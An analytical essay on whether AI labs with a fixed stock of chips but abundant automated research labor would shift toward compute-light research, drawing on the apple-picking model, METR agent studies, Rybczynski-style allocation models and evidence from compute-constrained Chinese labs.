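In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improved AI software. Random assignment would avoid a problem with Whitfill and Wu's data, in which labs with more compute also differed in many other ways. Ho and Whitfill also wanted to check whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. They warned that a full-scale test would require a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford.

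Nobody appears to have published a randomized test of compute budgets by late 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a test, with both labor and compute assigned to teams at random, among the data they would like AI companies to provide. They expect it to be expensive, so they suggest using AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

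The survey would reveal little about ρ. With α at 0.5, doubling labor makes progress 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is −0.1, a difference no manager could notice. With 1,000 times the labor, progress is about 5 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 18 times as fast if ρ is −0.1, which an experiment could plausibly detect. No lab could hire 1,000 times as many people for a test, so AI labor may be the only practical way to run the experiment.

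Some benchmarks come close to such an experiment. *TasteVal* compares researchers who all have the same compute budget, so it can't show how much a larger budget would help. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five AI agents chose how to divide a limited budget among experiments of different sizes. Most did worse than they had with a fixed set of trial runs, which suggests that those models, some now several generations old, were poor at choosing informative experiments.

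Results in *ResearchGym* (2026) typically stopped improving after about nine hours, as agents used more of their compute on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. This looks more like a shortage of good research labor than of compute. An experiment with weak agents could therefore make compute seem less important than it would be for a lab with capable automated researchers.

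## The case that the switch gives a one-time jump

A lab could also stall because its AI agents run out of improvements they are able to find. Adding more agents would then only make the lab stall sooner, and progress would stay slow until a better model arrived. If so, switching to research that needs little compute would give one jump in progress for each generation of models, however many chips the lab has.

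Cunningham and Shetty (2026) give a short mathematical model of this idea in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. A robot and a human pick apples from the same tree. The robot works more cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The apples represent undiscovered improvements in a research field, such as ways to make a training run cheaper.

### How the jump arises

In the model, humans can find all of a field's gains and agents can find only a share λ, which is their reach. For each unit of budget, humans and agents each find a fixed fraction of whatever is left within their reach, so every unit buys less than the one before. Once a lab has spent x on humans and y on agents:

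gains left = λ × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hx)

h and a are the speeds at which humans and agents search. The first term is the gains that agents can reach, and spending on either humans or agents reduces it. The second term is the gains beyond the agents' reach, which no amount of spending on agents changes.

If the lab spends its next unit of budget on agents, the yield is proportional to a times the reachable gains left. If it spends the unit on humans, the yield is proportional to h times all the gains left. The lab should pay for agents while their yield is higher and switch to humans when the two are equal. At that point the reachable gains make up a share h ÷ a of everything left, and the lab has spent this much on agents:

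y = (1 ÷ a) × ln[λ(a − h) ÷ ((1 − λ)h)]

The lab should spend nothing on agents if they can initially reach at most a share h ÷ a of the gains.

In an invented example, agents search five times as fast as humans, and one unit of budget would let humans find 63 percent of the gains in a field. The lab should then stop using agents once they can find only a fifth of the remaining gains.

| Share of gains agents can reach | Best budget for agents | Gains left when agents stop | Gains left if humans had that budget instead |
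|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.55 units | 25% | 57% |
| 60% | 0.36 units | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | none | 100% | 100% |

In the 80 percent field, agents find three quarters of the gains for about half a unit, while humans alone would need about 1.4 units. If the lab kept spending on agents, they would find almost nothing more, and humans with an equal budget would catch up at about 1.6 units. The "stall" after the lab switches to humans is a return to the old human pace, from a better starting point.

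Making the agents ten times faster would only cut the gains left in the 80 percent field from 25 percent to about 20 percent. A new model that could reach 90 percent of the gains would cut what is left to 12.5 percent. A lab with thousands of copies of the same agent would therefore finish its jump sooner, but the jump would be only slightly bigger.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work on a single optimization problem. Running the agent twice does not double that value, because the second run looks for gains that the first has already found.

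The argument depends on agents having a lower reach than humans. Forethought's estimates of a software-only intelligence explosion start from AI that has fully automated AI research. In the apple-picking model, that means a λ of at least 1, which removes this reason for a stall. The model therefore mainly applies to the period before labs have true automated researchers, or to a lab whose automated researchers turn out to be worse than people at some kinds of discovery.

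### Why agents would go where feedback is cheap

How far agents can get probably varies a lot between parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty drew what they call "very heuristic" diagrams of how it might vary. They expect agents to do poorly at improving pretraining, because it takes a long run and a lot of compute to tell whether a change works at scale, so finding a good change may require deep human thought. They expect agents to do well at elicitation, which means getting more out of a finished model with better prompts and surrounding software, because an agent can try hundreds of prompts with little compute and keep the best.

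METR, where both of them work, took a similar view in July 2026. It expected improvements in post-training, elicitation and inference to take little compute to check, and thought that small trial runs could sometimes replace full-scale runs in pretraining. Agents already do some of this work, and OpenAI said that month that one had saved its staff weeks of post-training work on a smaller model.

Even a lab with plenty of compute would therefore have a reason to change direction, because it would get the most from its agents in fields where they can quickly see whether an idea worked. A lab working in all three fields of the example above would put all its agents into the 80 percent and 60 percent fields.

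Fields with fast feedback often need little compute, but experiments that need little compute can also be slow. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that researched neural network architectures for ten weeks. The project used about 2,400 chip-hours, which would cost less than $5,000 at $2 an hour, and a typical run took two and a half hours. Yet about 90 percent of the ten weeks was spent on training runs or waiting for chips. A faster-thinking agent could have shortened only the other 10 percent.

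Cunningham and Shetty leave experiments out of their equations and treat progress as the result of thinking alone. They acknowledge that scarce compute may be a separate obstacle. Their model also assumes that agents search at random, whereas a real researcher would look first in the most promising places. They are not sure how much this difference would change the results.

### Agents on problems with a score

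Their best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026. An agent edited the program that trains a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one H100 chip, checked the result, and repeated. Over about two days it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 percent. The trials would have taken a little under 60 chip-hours, or about $120 at $2 an hour.

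Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, and he confirmed that their gains added up. But most were small adjustments to settings, and one was a change to the random seed, which usually helps only by luck. He said the work was not yet groundbreaking research and that the agents felt "cagey" about open-ended ideas. *AutoScientists* (2026), which put three cooperating teams of agents on the same task, mentions another weakness. The agents check their work against the same held-out text throughout the search, so some changes may survive because they suit that text.

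Humans have made much bigger discoveries than AI systems have in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that came out of the contest, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers of far larger models have since adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty describe two contributions from AI systems, both standard ways to speed up code, that cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent.

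METR used the same contest in July 2026 to measure what it calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and humans would make equal progress. Above that budget, humans would make more progress for the same spending. In the invented 80 percent field, the horizon is about 1.6 units.

METR first estimated the cost of progress by human researchers. It interviewed two prolific contributors, had an AI model judge the effort behind each record, and concluded that a 1 percent speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. That cost stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which fits the steady proportional returns that humans have in the apple-picking model. METR doubts that the cost would stay the same over a wider range.

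METR then ran agents based on six AI models, starting from the contest's 78th record. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster, with a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the tests.

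These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1 percent speedup costs humans only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The gains are also a little overstated. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

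The results support the apple-picking model only in part. METR saw the expected pattern of quick early gains followed by much smaller ones. But the newer models kept improving the program after spending thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending added roughly as much as the last. Returns therefore diminished steeply but did not stop. Record 78 also included some earlier improvements by AI, which under the model would have left less for later agents to find.

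In the study, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had all 32 chips available throughout. The two human contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all of their own records. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". At least in this contest, the agents were short of ideas rather than chips.

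### Agents on open-ended questions

In a contest like the speedrun, an agent can always see from its score whether it is getting closer to the goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score, in a project they call CRUX. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so that an agent could not look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives.

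For each paper, an agent running Opus 4.8 got the central question, six days, $3,000 of inference and separate credit for chips. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs: they misjudged what counts as publishable research, responded unimaginatively when a study design fell short, kept pursuing dead ends, managed their time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions.

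The agents' first ideas were similar to those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A bigger budget would not have helped these agents, since they didn't use up the one they had, and they seem to have reached the limit of what they could do.

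Kirgis and colleagues also found a reason to think the limit could change. During the project, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. If AI can recognize weak research better than it can avoid producing it, labs could use its judgments to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers can also recognize good research.

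Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the results probably don't reflect a quirk of one system. The bigger uncertainty is whether AI companies need this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions, as opposed to steadily improving a known score. If improving known scores is enough, agents could make a lot of progress for a lab without ever writing a good paper.

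### Whether agents' reach is rising fast enough

In the apple-picking model, progress becomes steady if each new generation of AI extends the agents' reach soon after they have exhausted the gains they could already reach. With the invented numbers, each generation that halves the share of gains beyond the agents' reach also halves the gains left. If new generations arrive every few months, the separate jumps would be hard to distinguish from continuous progress.

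On tasks with checkable answers, this has probably happened. Kinniment and colleagues measured the length of a task by how long a skilled human needs to do it, and found that the length models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

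But much of the improvement may be in speed rather than reach. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the compute a model needs to match a human expert mostly measures speed, while the quality of its final result is closer to a measure of reach. The models' compute savings have grown far faster than their final scores. Those scores may understate what agents could reach, however, because Opus 5.5 cost only about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts and might have gone further with an equal budget.

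*Infrathon* (2026) tests more directly how quickly agents run out of ideas. Agents tried to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models, either in one long run or in two or four shorter, independent runs that used the same total chip time. If agents ran out of ideas early, the best of the short runs would do about as well as the long one. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a whole system. On individual operations, the smallest tasks, the best of four short runs was slightly better. So the agents kept building on their earlier work when a problem was big enough, which is evidence against an early collapse in returns.

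However, taking more actions did not make up for weaker ideas. On one *Infrathon* task, a GLM model took 1,715 actions and a Qwen model took 884, but the GLM model's solution ran only 40 percent as fast as the Qwen model's.

Agents have made less progress where success is hard to check. In METR's November tests, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than humans at judging philosophical arguments. A likely reason, given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and math, where software can check an answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap is not fixed.

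In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Staff graded the models against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

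Those failures resemble the ones Kirgis and colleagues saw in models from earlier in 2026. Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not build frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to AI development. But both sets of results suggest that agents' research judgment is improving more slowly than their engineering. Cunningham and colleagues warn that agents could improve rapidly at some kinds of optimization but not others, in which case the slower kinds would hold back the whole process.

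Progress at Anthropic shows no sign of stalling so far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's study of the company as finding no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's faster pace began in October 2025 and has continued for about a year, through several model releases, which is much longer than a single jump would last. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the study that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, and that simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

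The apple-picking model fits everything in that record except the extrapolation. Cunningham and Shetty expected progress to look smooth in practice, because companies release new models often, human discoveries open up new gains for agents, and AI also helps humans with their own research. A series of overlapping jumps would look the same from outside as acceleration with no limit on what agents can discover. The two would look different only if new models stopped arriving, and that has not happened at any leading lab since agents became useful for research.

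A lab with a fixed stock of chips would still have to produce those new models. In the version of the apple-picking model where agents improve their successors, progress can sustain itself only if there are enough gains just beyond the agents' current reach. The rise in agents' reach since 2025 is good evidence that jumps can merge into steady progress. But labs were adding chips quickly during that time, so it is much weaker evidence that the same would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

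## When moving to compute-light research is the best use of a fixed compute budget

When a lab with a fixed stock of chips suddenly gains abundant research labor, the extra labor achieves more in compute-light research. Moving there is the best choice only if gains from compute-light research can replace gains from compute-heavy research. If the lab needs both kinds of gains, it may do better to put even more of its compute into compute-heavy research.

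### A lab with two directions

A small model makes this condition precise. All its numbers are invented. A lab works in one compute-heavy direction, such as testing new architectures, and one compute-light direction, such as improving the software around a finished model. Each direction turns experiment compute E and research labor N into progress:

heavy progress = E^0.8 × N^0.2

light progress = E^0.2 × N^0.8

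Each exponent is the percentage by which progress rises when the lab uses 1 percent more of that input. One percent more compute adds 0.8 percent to heavy progress but only 0.2 percent to light progress. Within each direction, σ between compute and labor is 1, so scarce compute doesn't cap progress in either direction the way it would if σ were below 1.

The lab starts with 100 units of compute and 100 units of labor. It puts 80 units of compute and 20 units of labor into the compute-heavy direction and the rest into the compute-light one. Each direction then makes 60.6 units of progress.

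To check this split, the lab can compare marginal returns, meaning the extra progress from one more unit of an input. Here, the marginal return is the exponent times the progress, divided by the amount of the input. One more unit of compute adds 0.8 × 60.6 ÷ 80, or about 0.61, in the heavy direction and 0.2 × 60.6 ÷ 20, also about 0.61, in the light direction. Labor adds about 0.61 in both directions too. If the returns differed, the lab could gain by moving a unit to the direction where it adds more. So if a unit of heavy progress is worth as much as a unit of light progress, this split is the best one.

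Now suppose AI raises labor 100-fold, to 10,000 units, while compute stays at 100. If the lab splits its labor and compute in the same percentages as before, heavy progress rises 2.5-fold, to 152, and light progress rises 40-fold, to 2,414. One more unit of compute would then add 24 units of light progress or 1.5 units of heavy progress, a 16-fold difference. Whether the lab should move compute to light research depends on how much more light progress is worth when there is already so much of it.

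### If the two kinds of progress add up

Suppose the lab's total progress is the sum of its progress from compute-heavy and compute-light research. Then a gain from better software can substitute for an equal gain from a better architecture, however much progress of either kind the lab has already made.

In this case the lab should shift quickly to the light direction. If labor doubles, the heavy direction's compute should fall from 80 units to 53, and its labor from 20 units to 13. Heavy progress then falls by a third, even though the lab has lost no chips or researchers. Once labor has quadrupled, all compute and labor should go to the light direction. When labor reaches 100 times its starting level, total progress is about 33 times its starting level.

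A lab that moves to compute-light research therefore still uses all its compute, but it runs experiments that each support a lot of thinking.

The general result is the Rybczynski theorem, from *Factor Endowment and Relative Commodity Prices* (Rybczynski, 1955). The paper studies an economy with two industries and two inputs, in which each industry relies more heavily on a different input. If one input grows and the relative price of the two goods stays the same, the industry that relies more on that input expands and the other shrinks in absolute terms. This happens because the growing industry also needs some of the second input and has to take it from the other industry. In the lab, the extra researchers need some chips, and those chips have to come from the compute-heavy direction.

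Rybczynski assumed that both inputs can move freely between industries. This is probably truer of an AI lab than of most economies. OpenAI moved most of the chips it had taken off Astra work to other models within a week, and a lab can reassign a copy of an automated researcher at once. Human specialists are harder to move, so a lab that still relied on them for its compute-heavy research would shift more slowly than the model implies.

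The assumption of a fixed relative price is more doubtful. Rybczynski showed that when an economy consumes its own output, the good that relies on the growing input always becomes cheaper relative to the other good. This weakens the shift toward that good, and both industries may grow. An AI lab also uses its own output, because it combines its discoveries in its next model. If progress from compute-light research becomes less valuable as the lab gets more of it, the case for moving to that research is weaker.

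### If the two kinds of progress multiply

Suppose instead that total progress is the geometric mean of heavy and light progress, which is the square root of their product. Doubling either kind then makes total progress 1.41 times as fast. Neither kind is useful without the other, but a lab can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

Total progress simplifies to E^0.5 × N^0.5 times a constant that depends on the split. The best split is the original one, with 80 percent of compute and 20 percent of labor in the heavy direction, however much labor the lab adds. Added labor makes each unit of compute more productive in the light direction, but it also makes light progress more plentiful and therefore less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

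With 100 times the labor, progress is 10 times as fast. A lab in this position would benefit greatly from automated researchers without moving any compute toward compute-light research. An outsider who saw no change in how the lab divided its compute could wrongly conclude that the extra labor had achieved little.

### If the slower kind sets the pace

In the last case, total progress equals the smaller of the two kinds of progress. This might be true if a new model couldn't be released until both the base model and the post-training had improved.

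If the lab keeps its old split after labor grows 100-fold, it makes 2,414 units of light progress and only 152 units of heavy progress. Almost all the light progress is wasted. The lab should therefore move compute and labor into the heavy direction until each direction makes 244 units of progress. About 99 percent of compute and 90 percent of labor are then in the heavy direction, and total progress is about four times as fast as at the start. The light direction needs less than one unit of compute to make this much progress because it still has more than 1,000 units of labor.

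Suppose a lab misjudged its situation and reversed its compute split, putting only 20 units into the compute-heavy direction while keeping 20 percent of its labor there. Progress in that direction and total progress would both be 17 percent slower than before the lab had any extra labor.

The table adds two cases between these extremes. The elasticity in its first column measures how easily one kind of progress replaces the other. It is different from σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which is 1 in every row.

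| How easily light progress replaces heavy progress | Heavy direction's share of compute | Heavy direction's share of labor | Progress with the best split | Progress with the old split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (they add up) | 0% | 0% | 33 times | 21 times |
| Easily (elasticity of 2) | 32% | 3% | 19 times | 16 times |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1, geometric mean) | 80% | 20% | 10 times | 10 times |
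| Poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 95% | 56% | 6 times | 4.7 times |
| Not at all (the smaller sets the pace) | 99% | 90% | 4 times | 2.5 times |

Compute moves to compute-light research when the elasticity is above 1, and to compute-heavy research when it is below 1.

The last two columns show that choosing the best split makes progress at most 1.6 times as fast as keeping the old one, while the best possible result varies about eightfold from the top of the table to the bottom. In this model, then, a lab's progress depends more on how its gains combine, which it cannot choose, than on whether it moves at the right time.

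Davidson's "strongest link" view puts AI research near the top of the table, and Cunningham and colleagues' example of two necessary algorithms puts it near the bottom. Both could be right at different times. Better software around an AI model might replace a larger model for a few months, until most of the possible gains from that software have been made. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar reason to expect temporary spurts. If the low-level code that runs on chips (kernels) already reaches half its maximum efficiency, further work can at most double it. A lab might then be right to move into such work and to leave it a few months later. The model behind the table has no such limits, so it probably exaggerates how completely a lab would abandon compute-heavy research when the two kinds of progress add together.

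Abundant labor also changes which research counts as compute-light. At the start, the light direction uses four units of labor for each unit of compute. In the case where the slower kind sets the pace, the heavy direction ends up with about 90, so by the definition based on that ratio, it is now far lighter than the light direction was at the start. An outsider who measured only compute per researcher would see a large move to compute-light research, even though the lab had put nearly all its chips into heavy research.

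### When researchers and experiments share chips

So far the model treats the extra labor as a gift. In reality, automated researchers run on chips too, so a lab that wants more thinking has to give up some experiments. Suppose the lab divides its research chips between K, the compute that runs the researchers, and E, the compute for experiments:

progress = E^α × (a × K)^(1−α)

Here a is the research labor the lab gets from one unit of inference compute. It rises when researchers need less compute to run. The exponent on experiments, α, is between 0 and 1.

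The best split puts a share 1 − α of the chips into running researchers, whatever the value of a. If α is 0.5, half the chips should run researchers, and if α is 0.8, a fifth should. If researchers need a tenth as much compute to run, the lab gets 10 times as much thinking from the same chips. This multiplies progress by 10^(1−α) at every split, so the best split stays the same.

This result holds for the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which σ is 1. For other values of σ, the best ratio of K to E changes in proportion to a^(σ−1). Suppose the lab starts with an even split, and researchers then come to need 100 times less compute to run. If σ is 1.3, the share of chips that run researchers should rise from 50 percent to 80 percent. If σ is 0.7, the figure for US manufacturing, the share should fall to 20 percent. When thinking and experiments are complements, experiments become relatively scarcer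 as thinking takes less compute, so the lab should use the compute it saves to run more of them.

Whitfill and Wu had to infer σ from wages and the price of compute. An automated researcher has no separate wage, because its cost is the chip time it uses. Once automated researchers do most of the labor, a lab could therefore estimate σ from its records of how it divides chips between those researchers and their experiments, without guessing salaries or chip prices.

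Published figures for this split are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues say there is no public data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference for research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older scenario, has the leading company in 2027 using 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. If that were the best split under a Cobb-Douglas formula, α would be between 0.78 and 0.88. Researchers who needed a tenth of the compute to run would then make progress only 1.3 to 1.7 times faster.

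AI researchers are getting cheaper to run, partly through their own work. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve its models, which helped cut serving costs by 20 percent. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on the small "draft" model that proposes words for the main model to check, and this increased the text generated with the same compute by more than 15 percent. If the two gains multiply, each chip can generate about 1.44 times as much text. With an α of 0.5, research would then progress about 1.2 times as fast, and the best split of compute between running researchers and running experiments would stay the same.

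*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares such savings to population growth. With a fixed number of chips, a lab can run more automated researchers only by reducing the compute each one uses. More capable researchers can take on more kinds of tasks, but the same chips must then cover all of them. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run researchers, and he leaves the split of chips between thinking and experiments to future research.

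More thinking may also reduce the number of experiments a lab needs by helping it choose better ones. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a 2.3-fold saving for the best model, which would need about 17 chip-hours to match an expert who used the full budget of 40. But that budget did not count the chip time the models spent thinking. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would save compute only if the thinking took less than the 23 chip-hours it freed. Jaffe and Sherburn also allowed only one experiment at a time on one chip, so the 2.3-fold figure measures time saved on the same hardware. A lab running the same research on fewer chips might save less.

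### OpenAI's hundredfold rise

In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, which runs coding agents for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. That looks puzzling if thinking should get a steady share of compute.

A share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have been 1 percent or less in January. OpenAI has not published the share itself, so in July it could have been a small part of research compute or most of it.

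A move to compute-light research could explain only a little of the rise. In the two-direction model, a lab with all its chips in the heavy direction would use 20 percent of them to run researchers, and a lab with all its chips in the light direction would use 80 percent, so a complete switch would raise the share only fourfold. A drop in the compute needed to run researchers doesn't explain much either unless σ is well above 1. With a σ of 1.3, the ratio of thinking to experiments would rise 100-fold only if researchers needed almost five million times less compute to run.

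The most likely explanation is that agents became able to do work that people had been doing. The formula for sharing chips assumes that automated researchers supply all the labor, but in January 2026 they supplied very little at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the agents' total running time in its research organization stayed below the staff's total working time until June. As agents take over tasks from people, spending shifts from salaries to chips, which can greatly raise the inference share without changing the balance between thinking and experiments.

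OpenAI's other figures fit this explanation. *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, the largest increase of any department. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), grew about 22-fold in the six months to July, much less than the 100-fold rise in the compute share. The difference may be because newer models used more compute per token, or because the two figures cover different groups of staff.

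Experiments were also increasing at the same time, and in August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company notes that its compute supply also grew a lot, so it did not have to choose between agents and experiments as a lab with a fixed stock of chips would. It also calls compute a "gating factor" for progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

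*Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats a shift of compute toward internal inference as a possible sign that AI is doing more of the research. That is reasonable while agents are still replacing people. Once agents do nearly all the labor, inference's share of compute could stop rising even as research speeds up, because under a Cobb-Douglas formula the split doesn't change when thinking takes less compute. After that, a company's records of how it divides its compute would be most useful for estimating σ. If inference's share kept rising as inference took less compute, that would suggest that thinking can replace experiments, and a falling share would suggest that it can't.

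Companies could probably produce these records without much trouble. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the measurement as moderately to highly feasible, because companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. The main difficulty is deciding which category each use of compute belongs in.

### What labs short of chips did

Some labs have already had to work with much less compute than their rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than 10 times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, are the closest thing to a real example of research under a compute shortage.

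A shortage of compute gives a lab some reason to take risks. Epoch AI argues that it pushes labs to try unusual algorithms that could save a lot of compute, while a leading lab may prefer proven recipes because a failed training run costs it many times more than it costs a lab with little compute. DeepSeek's two best-known methods both save compute, but a lab would need more compute to find one than the other.

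Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a method for reinforcement learning. Earlier methods often trained a second model to judge how well the first one was doing. With GRPO, the model instead writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the training rewards each answer according to how it compares with the group's average. This saves the compute that the second model would use. Researchers can test the method on a small finished model, so finding it was probably compute-light work. Using it to build a strong reasoning model takes more compute. Epoch AI, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

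The other, multi-head latent attention (MLA), changes the architecture. A language model stores a record of the text it has already processed and uses it to produce each new word. MLA compresses this record, so the model needs less memory to run. But to find out whether the compression harms the model, a lab has to pretrain models with it, and a good result in a small model may not hold in a large one. So MLA saves compute, but finding such a result takes a lot of it.

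The labs also saved compute by distilling their rivals' models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Four billion tokens of output are enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, to a smaller model. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 94.3 percent on the MATH benchmark, against 97.3 percent for R1. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 62.1 percent against 71.5 percent.

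Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling from the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The copying lab needs less compute because another lab has already trained the stronger model.

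Despite these savings, experiments still took most of MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D compute. If copying and small-scale work had been enough, the labs could have sharply cut the compute they used for experiments. Tang Jie of Z.ai has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference, and that many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

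This suggests that the limit is real, but it is weak evidence about a lab with very many automated researchers. One reason is that the labs had leaders to copy. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training OpenAI's model, although the OpenAI figure is a guess. DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked. A leading lab with a fixed stock of chips would have no such example to follow, and no stronger outside model to distill.

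Copying also makes it hard to tell which row of the table these labs were in. In the two-direction model, a lab with the same labor as the leader and a tenth of the compute would progress about half as fast if the two kinds of progress add up, a third as fast if they multiply, and a little under a quarter as fast if the slower kind sets the pace. But Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, which means they improved at about the same speed. Distillation and borrowed ideas could easily explain why they improved faster than all three predictions. Epoch AI also guesses that the compute gap stayed about the same size, which would mean that the smaller labs' stocks of chips grew about as fast as the leaders'. A lab with a fixed stock might not have kept pace.

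The Chinese labs were short of chips, but they also had little AI labor, because AI agents could do little research anywhere for most of 2024 to 2026. Epoch AI expects automated research to favor the companies with the most compute, because they can run more copies of the best models. The Chinese labs' choices therefore show only what a few hundred skilled people do when chips are scarce. A lab with a thousand times as much research labor for each unit of experiment compute might find methods that no small team had time to look for, but nobody has yet observed such a lab.

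## Whether improvements found at small scale hold at large scale

A lab with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments only if each one uses less compute. That helps if small experiments identify the methods that will work best in the lab's next large model. But some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones, and others stop helping as runs grow. A lab that relied on small runs could reject a method that would have greatly improved its next model, or commit a large run to one that doesn't help at that scale.

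Researchers express a method's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to get the same improvement without the method. If a new method needs 100 units of compute to produce a model as good as the old method produces with 300, its gain is 3. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of training compute.

### A lead that grows with compute

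The clearest example is the transformer, the architecture used in nearly all language models today. Starting in 2017, it replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one word at a time, whereas a transformer relates all the words to one another at once.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 28 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to the first-version figures in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). The paper's revised version gives 7.9 and 29 at two similar points. The gap grows because the two architectures improve with compute at different rates:

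reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute and A is a constant for each architecture. Reducible loss is the loss above a floor of 1.9, which no model can go below because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues estimated α at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 19 percent for a transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

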